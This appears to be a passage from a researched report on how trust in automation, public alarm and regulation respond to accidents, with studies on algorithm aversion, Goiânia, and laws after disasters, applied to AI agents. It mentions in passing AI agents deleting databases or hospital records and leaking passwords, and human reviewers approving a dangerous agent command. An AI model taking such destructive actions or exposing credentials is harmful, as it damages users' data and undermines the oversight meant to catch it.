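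Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives as:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Trust in trial t depends on trust in the previous trial, on how well the plant performed in both trials, and on whether a fault occurred in either. The number φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over, and a(t) is random variation.

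Suppose, using invented values, that a fault lowers trust by 3 points, φ₁ is 0.7, and the fault has no separate delayed effect. If performance is otherwise steady, trust will be 2.1 points below normal one trial later, 1.5 points below after two and 1 point below after three. As long as φ₁ is less than 1, the equation always produces a spike, because the effect of a fault fades by itself over later trials. The observer in the Bayesian example instead treats a failure as information that only further evidence can outweigh. The equation fits the ratings over a few dozen trials, which is little evidence of how people would feel months after a serious accident.

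The ratings have another weakness. Lee and Moray told participants to judge the plant by its predictability and dependability, as well as by their faith and trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling* notes that these instructions may have encouraged participants to match their ratings to the plant's performance.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known follow-up, a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray that also used a simulated pasteurisation plant. The 2021 attempt found patterns inconsistent with the original. It did not test the 1992 experiment directly, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact shape of a recovery curve from this kind of task.

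### Why people keep using machines they distrust

People sometimes keep using a machine after their trust in it falls. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators' use of automatic controls depended on their trust in the controls and their confidence in their ability to control the system manually. A model that combined these two factors with each person's general bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. An operator who has lost some trust in an automatic pump may well leave it on if he thinks he would do worse by hand.

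Operators also watched controls more often when they distrusted them. They were being more cautious, but the automation may still have been doing as much as before. Similarly, a developer who no longer trusts her agent might keep it running but read more of its output.

Confidence in manual control can keep operators from switching to automation. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand. Operators stayed with manual control even when it led to catastrophic failure. They did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible.

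### Errors by algorithms and errors by people

Abandoning a machine can be a mistake if the alternative is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, the task was to predict how well business students had done from their application data. In the other two, it was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, but in one study someone else's.

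In four of the studies, Dietvorst and his co-authors varied what people saw before choosing. Some saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, some saw only a person's, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Even so, in all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it.

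Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 had watched the model outperform the person. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the airline studies the difference was not statistically significant for this group. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing a person's forecasts, which were worse, significantly lowered confidence in the person in only one of the four studies.

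The lower confidence was partly justified. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Participants who had seen the model's errors expected about 15, which was more accurate. Choosing the person over the model was still a mistake, and in the first study it meant an average bonus of $1.38 instead of $1.78.

Many people still chose the model after seeing its forecasts. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. The errors were also small and had no victims. People made their choice in the same session, so the studies don't show how long the aversion lasts.

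People seem to mind imperfect algorithms less when they have some control over them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three later studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. By analogy, an "undo" button or the power to interrupt might keep people using an agent after a failure, whether or not these controls made the next failure less likely.

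### From one AI system to the others

An incident could make people more cautious about AI in general only if they held one system's failure against other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. Their 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, mostly concerned government services. In the first, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care had fallen from 56 to 32 after a recalculation. Half were told that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. The two groups then rated how likely an algorithm or a person, respectively, would be to make mistakes doing the same job in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for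 the person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and her co-authors think the reason is that algorithms all look alike to outsiders. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms in such jobs at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 for people in the same jobs. In another study, telling some participants that different contractors had built the algorithms, and that the algorithms had little in common, lowered the expected chance of failure from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person. This information should have made little difference if people simply disliked algorithms. But it also made the expected conclusion fairly obvious, so some participants may just have followed the hint.

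Human oversight removed the effect too. Participants who read about a failed algorithm rated another algorithm at 5.39, but only at 4.30 if a person would make the final decision. They did not know how well that person would check. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through, so the promise of human oversight may reassure people more than it protects them.

Longoni and colleagues also found that participants who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for benefits that an algorithm would calculate, although most of the averages were still on the "likely to apply" side of the scale. People who need the money may have little choice but to apply.

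In these experiments, people expected more failures from the next algorithm than from the next person. But everyone had read about a failure, so the results don't show how much the article raised that expectation. Three of the studies partly addressed this problem by telling everyone that 35–40% of such benefit calculations were inaccurate.

Generalising from one system to another is sometimes correct. Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so if one agent deletes a database because of a weakness in the underlying model, other companies' agents built on that model may share the weakness. Government agencies, however, buy or build separate systems, so an error in Arkansas may be little guide to Kentucky's system. Similarly, a crash by one company's self-driving car is weaker evidence about a competitor's car if the two use different software.

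A failure by one AI system might lower trust in many others and still provoke less anger than the same failure by a person. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people reacted less negatively to a brand's harmful mistake if an algorithm had caused it, and were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible.

People with detailed knowledge of a system may be less likely to generalise from one machine's failure to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a study in which pilots could keep their trust in reliable drones while working with faulty ones. Presenting the drones as different types had no apparent effect on the pilots' trust. The sample was small, and military pilots are not typical of the public.

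### Language models and agents

Language models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, which makes their errors difficult to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) gives the abstract of a study on this. In laboratory experiments, people assumed that tasks difficult for humans would also be difficult for an AI, so they concluded too much from its failures on easy tasks and its successes on hard ones. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users similarly drew strong conclusions from answers that were no less informative than others but looked less like what they expected.

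If the same bias applies to agents, people's alarm at a failure will be a poor guide to its danger. An agent that makes a silly arithmetic mistake may lose more trust than one that copies a password into a public file, because a careful engineer might also make the second mistake.

Newer studies of AI agents appear to conflict. Users in the 2025 study of data permissions became warier after an agent made a mistake, but in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents reviewed less carefully than those who did not. These findings can both be true, because the users were responding to a mistake by the agent that was asking them for permission, while the developers may have been thinking of other people's agents or of problems that did them no harm.

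Lee's results suggest another reason why developers might keep using agents after a failure. The operators he studied weighed their trust in the automation against their confidence in doing the job themselves. A developer who has relied on an agent for a year may be slower at writing code than she was, or may be maintaining a program she never fully understood. She could lose a lot of trust in the agent and still prefer it to working by hand. As agents improve and her own skills fade, it would take a larger failure to change what she lets the agent do.

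## How societies amplify or dampen alarm after an event

A developer who loses a database may change her mind about AI agents, but the public can react only to accidents it hears about. What the public hears, if anything, depends on the people who report, explain, argue over or ignore an accident. Their choices help explain why some small accidents cause months of uproar while some hazards that kill thousands of people a year attract little attention.

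In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed a framework that researchers still use to study how societies amplify or dampen alarm. They wanted to know why events that experts consider minor can have enormous social and economic effects. One of their main examples was the accident at Three Mile Island. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power.

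### From an event to its ripples

The term "amplification" comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens some parts, weakens others and sends it on. Kasperson and colleagues apply the idea to news of a hazard and call the weakening **attenuation**.

An event first produces signals, such as eyewitness accounts, measurements and pictures. The people and organisations that pass these on, known in the framework as "stations", include scientists, the agency responsible for the hazard, journalists, campaigners, and ordinary people talking to friends and co-workers. A message can change twice at each station, because people may misunderstand what they hear and then retell it selectively.

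Heavy coverage of an event can cause alarm even when it is balanced, since reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Public arguments between experts can also cause alarm, because people may start to doubt that anyone understands the hazard. So can dramatic reports, such as the one during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor.

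People then decide what the event means and what to do about it. They use mental shortcuts such as availability, ask what the event reveals about future dangers, and take cues from their political or social group. A place or product may also become stigmatized, so people avoid it even when it is harmless.

This behaviour has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lower property prices and new regulation. Other people notice and react in turn, which spreads the consequences further. For example, Switzerland recalled a prestigious cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, regardless of producer, then fell by over 25%.

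Secondary effects can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

### The 1987 accident in Goiânia

An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia shows all these stages. In late 1985, a private clinic moved and left behind a radiation therapy machine without notifying the licensing authority, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988). In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal removed the radioactive part of the machine and broke it open. The caesium salt inside glowed blue in the dark. Families shared out fragments the size of rice grains, and children rubbed the powder on their skin. Nearly two weeks passed before anyone recognised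 the illnesses that followed as radiation poisoning. Four people died, one man lost an arm, and monitoring found contamination on the bodies or clothes of 249 people.

The accident was an important warning, because a deadly object had been lying in an abandoned building for almost two years without the regulator's knowledge. But according to the IAEA, the early press coverage was sensational, often wrong and critical of the authorities, and became more responsible only later.

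Some of the people passing on the news had reasons to exaggerate. *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988) draws on visits to Goiânia during the panic and about seven months after the accident. It reports that a politician from a minority party had arranged for a physicist from the German Green Party to investigate, and the press published the physicist's grossly exaggerated radiation readings. Rival states also played up the danger to manipulate the prices of goods from Goiás, Goiânia's state.

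Brazil's nuclear energy commission tried to calm people by distributing 250,000 copies of a pamphlet and running a 24-hour telephone line, but its clean-up workers found that residents also judged the danger by watching them. People believed their house was clean if a worker would accept a glass of water or a coffee there. The workers also had to mute their radiation monitors in front of the public, because the clicking alarmed people.

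About 112,000 people in Goiânia, a city of about a million, were monitored for contamination, and 74% of them came voluntarily because they were afraid. Petterson, who puts the total at 125,000, reports that about 5,000 of the first 60,000 had symptoms such as rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea. None of those 5,000 was contaminated. Elsewhere in Brazil, hotels turned away people from Goiânia, airline pilots refused to fly with them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates stating that they were uncontaminated.

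The economic damage spread much further than the caesium. Within two weeks of the announcement, the wholesale value of the state's farm produce had fallen by half, although the main crops grew outside the city and nobody had found any contamination in them. Occupancy at a nearby hot-spring resort dropped by about 35%. The IAEA reports a smaller fall, of a quarter, in sales of the state's main products. That is close to Petterson's estimate that officially recorded sales fell by an average of 30% in October and November, a loss of perhaps $20 million.

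Under political and social pressure, the authorities also set the radiation limits for evacuating houses and restricting access at roughly a tenth of the lowest levels in international recommendations. This left them with 3,500 cubic metres of waste to store. The state of Rio de Janeiro quickly banned the burial of nuclear waste within its borders, and Brazil tightened its control over radioactive sources like the one in the clinic.

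Getting screened was reasonable, because at first nobody knew where all the powder had gone, and about one in 450 of the people checked was contaminated. Refusing to buy the state's cotton was much harder to justify. Much of the loss fell on farmers and hotel owners who had nothing to do with the clinic. After an AI incident, a company could similarly lose customers, or people could be frightened away from harmless products, without anyone withdrawing the kind of permission that made the incident possible.

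Goiânia provides little evidence on how long the alarm lasted. Petterson's second visit ended in May 1988, and he called for more research into which effects would persist. The State of Nevada NWPO's *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988) used Goiânia to consider the possible effects of a minor accident at a planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada. It concluded that a single nuclear accident was unlikely to directly cause a significant shift in established patterns, such as how many people visited or retired there.

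### Serious hazards that cause little alarm

Kasperson and colleagues also listed indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and highly carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter as well-documented hazards that had attracted relatively little public interest in the United States. Radon is a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993), a study of public reactions, used a 1980s news report that blamed radon for 5,000 to 20,000 lung-cancer deaths a year in the country. The Goiânia accident killed four people. Both hazards involve radiation, so fear of radiation alone can't explain why Goiânia caused panic and radon did not.

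One difference is that radon rarely makes news. The news media give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic hazards, and a death from radon looks like any other death from lung cancer. Radon deaths come long after the exposure and usually can't be traced to a particular house, so reporters have no single event to cover.

People may also feel safer because of their own experience. Kasperson and colleagues point out that direct experience of a hazard can alarm people, as with a tornado, or reassure them, as with driving. Most people who drive without a seat belt arrive unharmed, and each trip seems to confirm that the belt is unnecessary. Similarly, each harmless command a developer approves can seem to confirm that checking is unnecessary.

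Attenuation can also start with the officials who assess a hazard. In 1984, when the US Environmental Protection Agency was deciding what to do about ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, it concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was worried about them. The agency knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source of exposure. But from the start, the press, politicians and public heard about cancer risks from food and water, not from air, and exhaust fumes caused almost none of the alarm that contaminated pancake mix did.

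Sometimes no signal reaches anyone who could act on it. The machine in Goiânia was dangerous for nearly two years before the men broke it open, but the clinic had not told the regulator about it. Even after people fell ill, doctors did not at first suspect radiation. The radiation was discovered only when one of the victims connected the illnesses with the capsule and took what was left of it to the public health department.

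People have to ignore most hazards, since nobody could live normally while responding to every risk they came across. But they can't easily tell in advance which ones they should worry about. The James Hutton Institute blog post *It was like the Titanic*, by a risk researcher, gives the example of the Grenfell Tower fire in London, where a consensus that people had overlooked the danger emerged only after the disaster.

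Many failures of AI agents are more like radon than Goiânia. The everyday problems that developers reported in Wu and colleagues' survey, such as passwords left in generated code, may cause harm months later or not at all, and the victim may never trace the harm to an agent. When a failure is more serious, the company that built or deployed the agent may well be the first to learn of it. That company can then influence which part of the problem everyone else hears about, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with EDB.

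### Is there a correct amount of alarm?

The most persistent objection to the framework is that nobody can call a reaction amplified without knowing how large it should have been. The Hutton post traces this objection to a 1988 article by the sociologist Arie Rip. A researcher can count how often people mention the Zika virus on Twitter, for example, but cannot say how many mentions are too many, because the framework provides no scale and no midpoint between amplification and attenuation. The post argues that this tempts researchers to treat the experts' estimate as the correct one, so that calling a risk "amplified" becomes a way to dismiss people who want more done about it.

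Kasperson and colleagues tried to rule this out by writing that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts, and by counting the social consequences as part of the risk. Goiânia's farmers, for example, lost their income whether or not their customers were right to be afraid. But this position is hard to reconcile with the question they set out to answer, which was why events that experts consider minor cause so much concern. In asking it, they took the experts' judgment as the baseline, and experts can be badly wrong about a new technology.

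The objection matters less for measuring changes in caution. If a company checks more of its agents' actions after an accident than before, it has become more cautious, whatever the ideal number of checks may be. The objection still applies to claims that the company now checks too many.

A related complaint is that the framework can explain any outcome after the fact. Its users can attribute great damage to amplification if the risk was heavily publicised, or to attenuation if it was ignored. Kasperson and colleagues conceded in 1988 that their framework was not yet a full theory, and that it remained to be seen whether such a theory could predict public responses to new risks. To meet the complaint, researchers would have to test parts of the framework separately. They have tested at least two: how news changes as people pass it on, and which features of an event are associated with a large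 impact.

### How a warning changes as people pass it on

Some critics thought the framework oversimplified the media. In a study published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001), researchers concluded that the framework raised useful questions but could not fully explain the effects of many competing media. They also rejected the idea that the public passively absorbs what experts say, because people combined news reports with their own experience and knowledge.

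The criticism is only partly fair, because Kasperson and colleagues included conversations between friends, neighbours and co-workers, and treated everyone who receives a message as a station. But they admitted that little was known about these informal networks, which matter much more now that a developer can tell thousands of strangers about a deleted database.

In 2015, Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues published an experiment on this kind of transmission. According to PsyPost, they arranged people in chains of ten. The first person in each chain read six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and passed on what they had learned to the second, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the way, and the versions in different chains grew less alike.

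As participants passed along information about triclosan, they conveyed how dangerous they thought it was more reliably than they conveyed the facts. They adjusted the message to fit what they already believed, and the altered message then influenced the next person's judgment. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases tended to become more extreme, even if the original message contradicted them.

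A community of worried developers might therefore exaggerate a minor agent failure, while enthusiasts might play down a serious one as the fault of careless users. Averaging the two groups' reactions would reveal little about either. The experiment only roughly models this because each participant in a chain got the news from one other person. In real life, people hear several versions of a story and can look up the original report, although many won't.

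Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe the result as social amplification. They cite research suggesting that such processes can rapidly change attitudes and behaviour across whole populations. If so, the size of an incident may be a poor guide to the size of the reaction, because the same story could fade in one network and spread in another.

### Which events have the largest impact

The best test of the framework as a whole compares many events. *Social amplification of risk*, a report on the media and public response to 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification strongly affected the events' social and economic impact and depended systematically on their characteristics. Burns and colleagues published a more detailed analysis of 108 events, apparently from the same collection. Almost all occurred in North America between 1976 and 1987, and they ranged from plane crashes and chemical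 leaks to vaccine side effects.

The researchers measured the stages of the framework separately. A physicist, a chemist and a geographer rated how many people each event had exposed to danger, how many it had harmed, and how much area and property it had affected. A news database supplied the number of follow-up stories and how long they continued. Students at the University of Oregon read a short description of each event, then rated how badly the people in charge seemed to be managing such risks, how likely similar harm was in the future, and what they would be willing to do about it. A panel of 12 specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics estimated the political and economic impact.

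Burns and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of how each factor might lead to the next. Each coefficient is the expected change in one factor, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. The scale of an event, meaning the number of people and the area exposed to danger, affected its impact by three routes.

| Route from scale to impact | Calculation | Effect |
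|---|---|---|
| Through media coverage | 0.35 × 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Through public response | 0.44 × 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Through expected future risk, then public response | 0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 0.41 |

An event one standard deviation larger than average tended to have an impact 0.41 standard deviations above average. All of that effect came through the reactions of the press and the public, as the framework predicts. Media coverage, public response, casualties and property damage together explained about 62% of the variation in impact.

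The number of casualties had some influence on media coverage but no detectable direct effect on public response. Perceived mismanagement affected an event's impact more than casualties did, and about as much as property damage. The students were barely willing to act (1.15 on a scale from 0 to 8) after reading about a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people. They were far more willing (5.08) after reading that flour and pancake mixes contained high levels of EDB, and they also thought such risks were badly managed.

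These results have serious limitations. The "public response" is what students said they would do after reading a sentence or two, and the "impact" is a panel's opinion. The panellists may have rated events higher if they remembered them from the news, which would exaggerate the effect of coverage. In the model, coverage leads to impact, but impacts such as a new regulation or a falling share price also attract coverage. When Burns and colleagues repeated the study with new students and a new panel, the main conclusions held, but many of the coefficients changed. The ranking of the factors is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

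The best-supported factor is how many people could imagine themselves as victims. When someone poisoned packages of the painkiller Tylenol, few people were harmed, but a great many had the product at home. Burns and colleagues cite an estimate that the poisonings cost shareholders of the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, $2.11 billion, and other makers of over-the-counter drugs about $4.06 billion. An AI incident should cause more alarm if it involves a system that millions of people use than if it involves a specialised tool, even if the damage is the same.

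Dread and unfamiliarity probably also amplify alarm. Kasperson (2012) writes in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* that events people dread or poorly understand have a high potential for secondary effects, and that distrust of the institutions in charge plays an important part. Burns and colleagues did not measure dread or familiarity, so the evidence for their effects comes mainly from surveys and from cases such as Three Mile Island and Goiânia. The evidence on public disputes between experts also comes mainly from these sources. Experts disagree openly about AI agents, which makes amplification more likely.

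Companies and regulators can influence signs of mismanagement more than any other factor after an event. Among the 108 events, one of those the students blamed least on bad management was a manufacturer's voluntary recall of chocolate bars after tests found salmonella. Similarly, a company that promptly withdraws a faulty agent and explains what went wrong might face less alarm than one that conceals the failure. It might also face less pressure to restrict its other agents, even if they have the same fault.

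## How accidents lead to new rules

Public pressure after an accident changes what a technology is allowed to do only if someone with authority acts on it, and passing a law is the most durable way to do so. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars of regulation often claim that new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event shows the public what can go wrong in an unregulated market, and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate it.

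Many laws were passed in response to accidents. But plenty of accidents lead to no law, and the laws that do follow often contain proposals much older than the accident. Political scientists have developed three theories, mostly from American cases, that help explain why.

### Focusing events

John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, used "focusing event" broadly to mean a disaster, a symbol that suddenly caught on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, argues for limiting the term to disasters. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that harms a particular place or community, or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention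 one will attract. In his own research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event.

Simultaneous discovery matters because companies and officials usually hear of problems before the public does and can settle them quietly. With a focusing event, they find out no earlier than the public. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen or contain the argument.

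A plane crash fits the definition because the deaths happen all at once, even though cars kill far more people than planes. Deaths from radon don't fit, since they are scattered over years and places. Many failures of AI agents fit poorly because the company involved may know of them well before the public does.

### Policy windows

Government action depends on more than attention. In Kingdon's theory, three things develop more or less independently: the problems people want solved, the proposals that specialists work on, and the political situation, including who holds power. A **policy window** is a short period in which someone can bring all three together. Those who try are called policy entrepreneurs, and many have been promoting the same proposal for years.

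In an invented example, an engineer at a government agency drafts a rule that would prevent AI agents from changing hospital records unless a backup exists. For three years, nobody with influence thinks this is a problem. Then the rule's main opponent loses an election, and shortly afterward an agent deletes a month of appointments at a large hospital. The agency adopts the rule within weeks. If the engineer had not already drafted it, officials might have spent those weeks arguing about what to do. An election win might also have let the opponent block the rule until people lost interest.

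Kingdon held that a focusing event needs an "accompaniment", meaning that it draws on ideas already in circulation. Birkland adds that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create new policies by itself. People who want change have to act before attention fades, so their opponents can often win by delaying.

### Long periods of stability

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy can stay the same for decades and then change quickly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that part of their answer is the "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and which institutions can make decisions about it. Policy can change when the monopoly breaks down.

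American nuclear policy was once under such a monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted civilian nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress dominated decisions, and the accepted view was that reactors would produce cheap and safe electricity. Greater attention to an issue usually brings more negative attention, which is bad for the people in charge. By the mid-1970s, many people saw nuclear power as risky, several congressional committees had become involved, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the job of regulating the industry rather than promoting it.

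This theory helps explain why the same accident might transform one industry and barely affect another. When the monopoly is intact, its members can treat the accident as a technical matter and deal with it themselves, but an accident may end a monopoly that is already weak. The theory also suggests how an accident could produce a reset, because the arrangement that replaces a monopoly can be stable for a long time.

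### Four accidents that led to rules

The four cases below differ greatly in the harm done, from more than 300 deaths to none.

| Accident | Harm | Main rule that followed | Delay | Earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | 105–107 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | About 8 months | Bill introduced in 1933 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Partial meltdown, no known deaths | Emergency-planning rule, August 1980 | About 17 months | Federal task force report of 1978 |
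| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | About 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | About 17 months | Bills debated since the 1970s |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | 346 deaths | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 2020 | 26 months after the first crash, 21 after the second | No comparable bill |

**Elixir Sulfanilamide.** In 1937, a Tennessee company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, in a liquid form that children would take. It dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company sold the mixture without testing its safety, which the 1906 law allowed. The mixture killed 107 people according to the US Food and Drug Administration, and 105 according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995).

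A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the two sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937 but that Congress had still not acted. The deaths ended the delay, and FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with reshaping the bill's sections on drugs. Manufacturers now had to apply to the government and show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act also gave FDA authority over cosmetics, as USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* notes, although cosmetics had nothing to do with the poisoning.

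The 1938 Act was a clear reset. Before it, a company could sell a new drug without anyone's permission. Afterwards, the company first had to make a case that the drug was safe, no matter how long ago the last poisoning had been. The Act was still the basis of American drug regulation when Ballentine wrote about it more than 40 years later.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and some of its fuel melted, but the accident did no visible damage outside the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then demanded many changes, including better training for operators and better control rooms. Its emergency-planning rule required preparations to protect people within about 10 miles of a reactor and to control contaminated food within about 50 miles. A federal task force had recommended those distances in December 1978, three months before the accident.

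The absence of visible damage at Three Mile Island affected the political argument. Birkland compared the congressional debates about Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez and found that nuclear companies were much more willing than oil companies to talk about their accident. The nuclear companies presented it as a success, saying that backup systems had prevented a disaster.

Baumgartner and Jones found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was "for all practical purposes, dead" as early as 1974, so they reject the common belief that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ended the construction of nuclear plants there. Some of the consequences that Kasperson and colleagues attributed to the accident might therefore have followed without it. Researchers who compare policy before and after an accident can easily attribute to the accident a trend that was already under way.

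When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, television showed oil-covered birds and beaches in what Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Birkland thinks a spill in an industrial port would have caused less shock. After the Alaska spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and discussed spills in general.

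Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills, and especially about whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In 1986 it had set up a clean-up fund without authorising anyone to spend the money. The Oil Pollution Act settled the argument by leaving the state laws in place. It also made the fund usable, raised the limits on shipowners' liability, and required spill response plans. The Act phased out single-hull tankers by 2015, so shipowners were still replacing tankers because of it more than two decades after news coverage of the spill had ended.

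The **Boeing 737 MAX** case is the closest to the problem of AI autonomy, because an automatic system could act without the pilots' approval. Software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees.

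After the first crash, the FAA issued instructions for pilots and let the planes keep flying. It grounded them three days after the second crash. Kingdon had argued that people can dismiss one accident as a fluke but may see two close together as a trend. The regulators' behaviour fits that argument and the earlier Bayesian example, in which a second failure soon after the first made a basic fault much more likely.

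The 2020 Act required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that can change a plane's flight path automatically, and gave the agency more control over company employees who do certification work on its behalf. In October 2018, less than four weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more of this work. The crashes therefore at least partly reversed a gradual extension of trust. Two years after the Act, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX from its deadline for new cockpit alerts, on condition that Boeing added other safety features.

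The FAA grounded the plane in three days and let it fly again after 20 months. Congress took much longer to pass the Act, but it changed the procedure for certifying later planes.

In the three cases with an earlier proposal, a rule followed within a year and a half, while the one case without an earlier proposal took longer. Kingdon's theory predicts this pattern, but four cases are too few to establish the theory, and the 737 MAX case shows that Congress can act without a ready-made bill.

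### Counting accidents instead of laws

These cases are a biased sample because this section includes only accidents that were followed by new rules. Suppose 100 serious accidents lead to 10 laws. A historian who starts from the laws will find a disaster behind each one and conclude that disasters always lead to reform, without coming across the other 90 accidents. Birkland raises a related problem about his own field, which is that scholars tend to study areas prone to disasters and so may be choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain.

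A better method is to take every event of one kind and count what followed. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, did this for 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, excluding those connected with gangs or other crime and most killings within families. They also collected all 20,409 firearm bills introduced in state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

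Luca and his co-authors compared how legislation changed in a state after a shooting with how it changed over the same period in other states. This comparison works if the timing of shootings is more or less random. To check, they tested 32 state characteristics, and only unemployment predicted shootings. They also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with invented shootings, which had no effect, as expected.

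A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the following year by 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3%. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, it would take 125 deaths in other gun murders to produce as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

Only about one bill in six passed, so the effect on bills is weak evidence of the effect on laws. The researchers found that the effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature.

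| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | +115% | Decrease (not significant) |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The clearest legal consequence of a mass shooting was that Republican legislatures passed about twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions. Many Republican voters believe that armed citizens prevent gun crime, and a shooting gives their representatives an occasion to act on that belief. After school shootings in Florida and Texas, for example, legislators made it easier for teachers to carry guns. Supporters of gun rights were also better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as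 the National Rifle Association.

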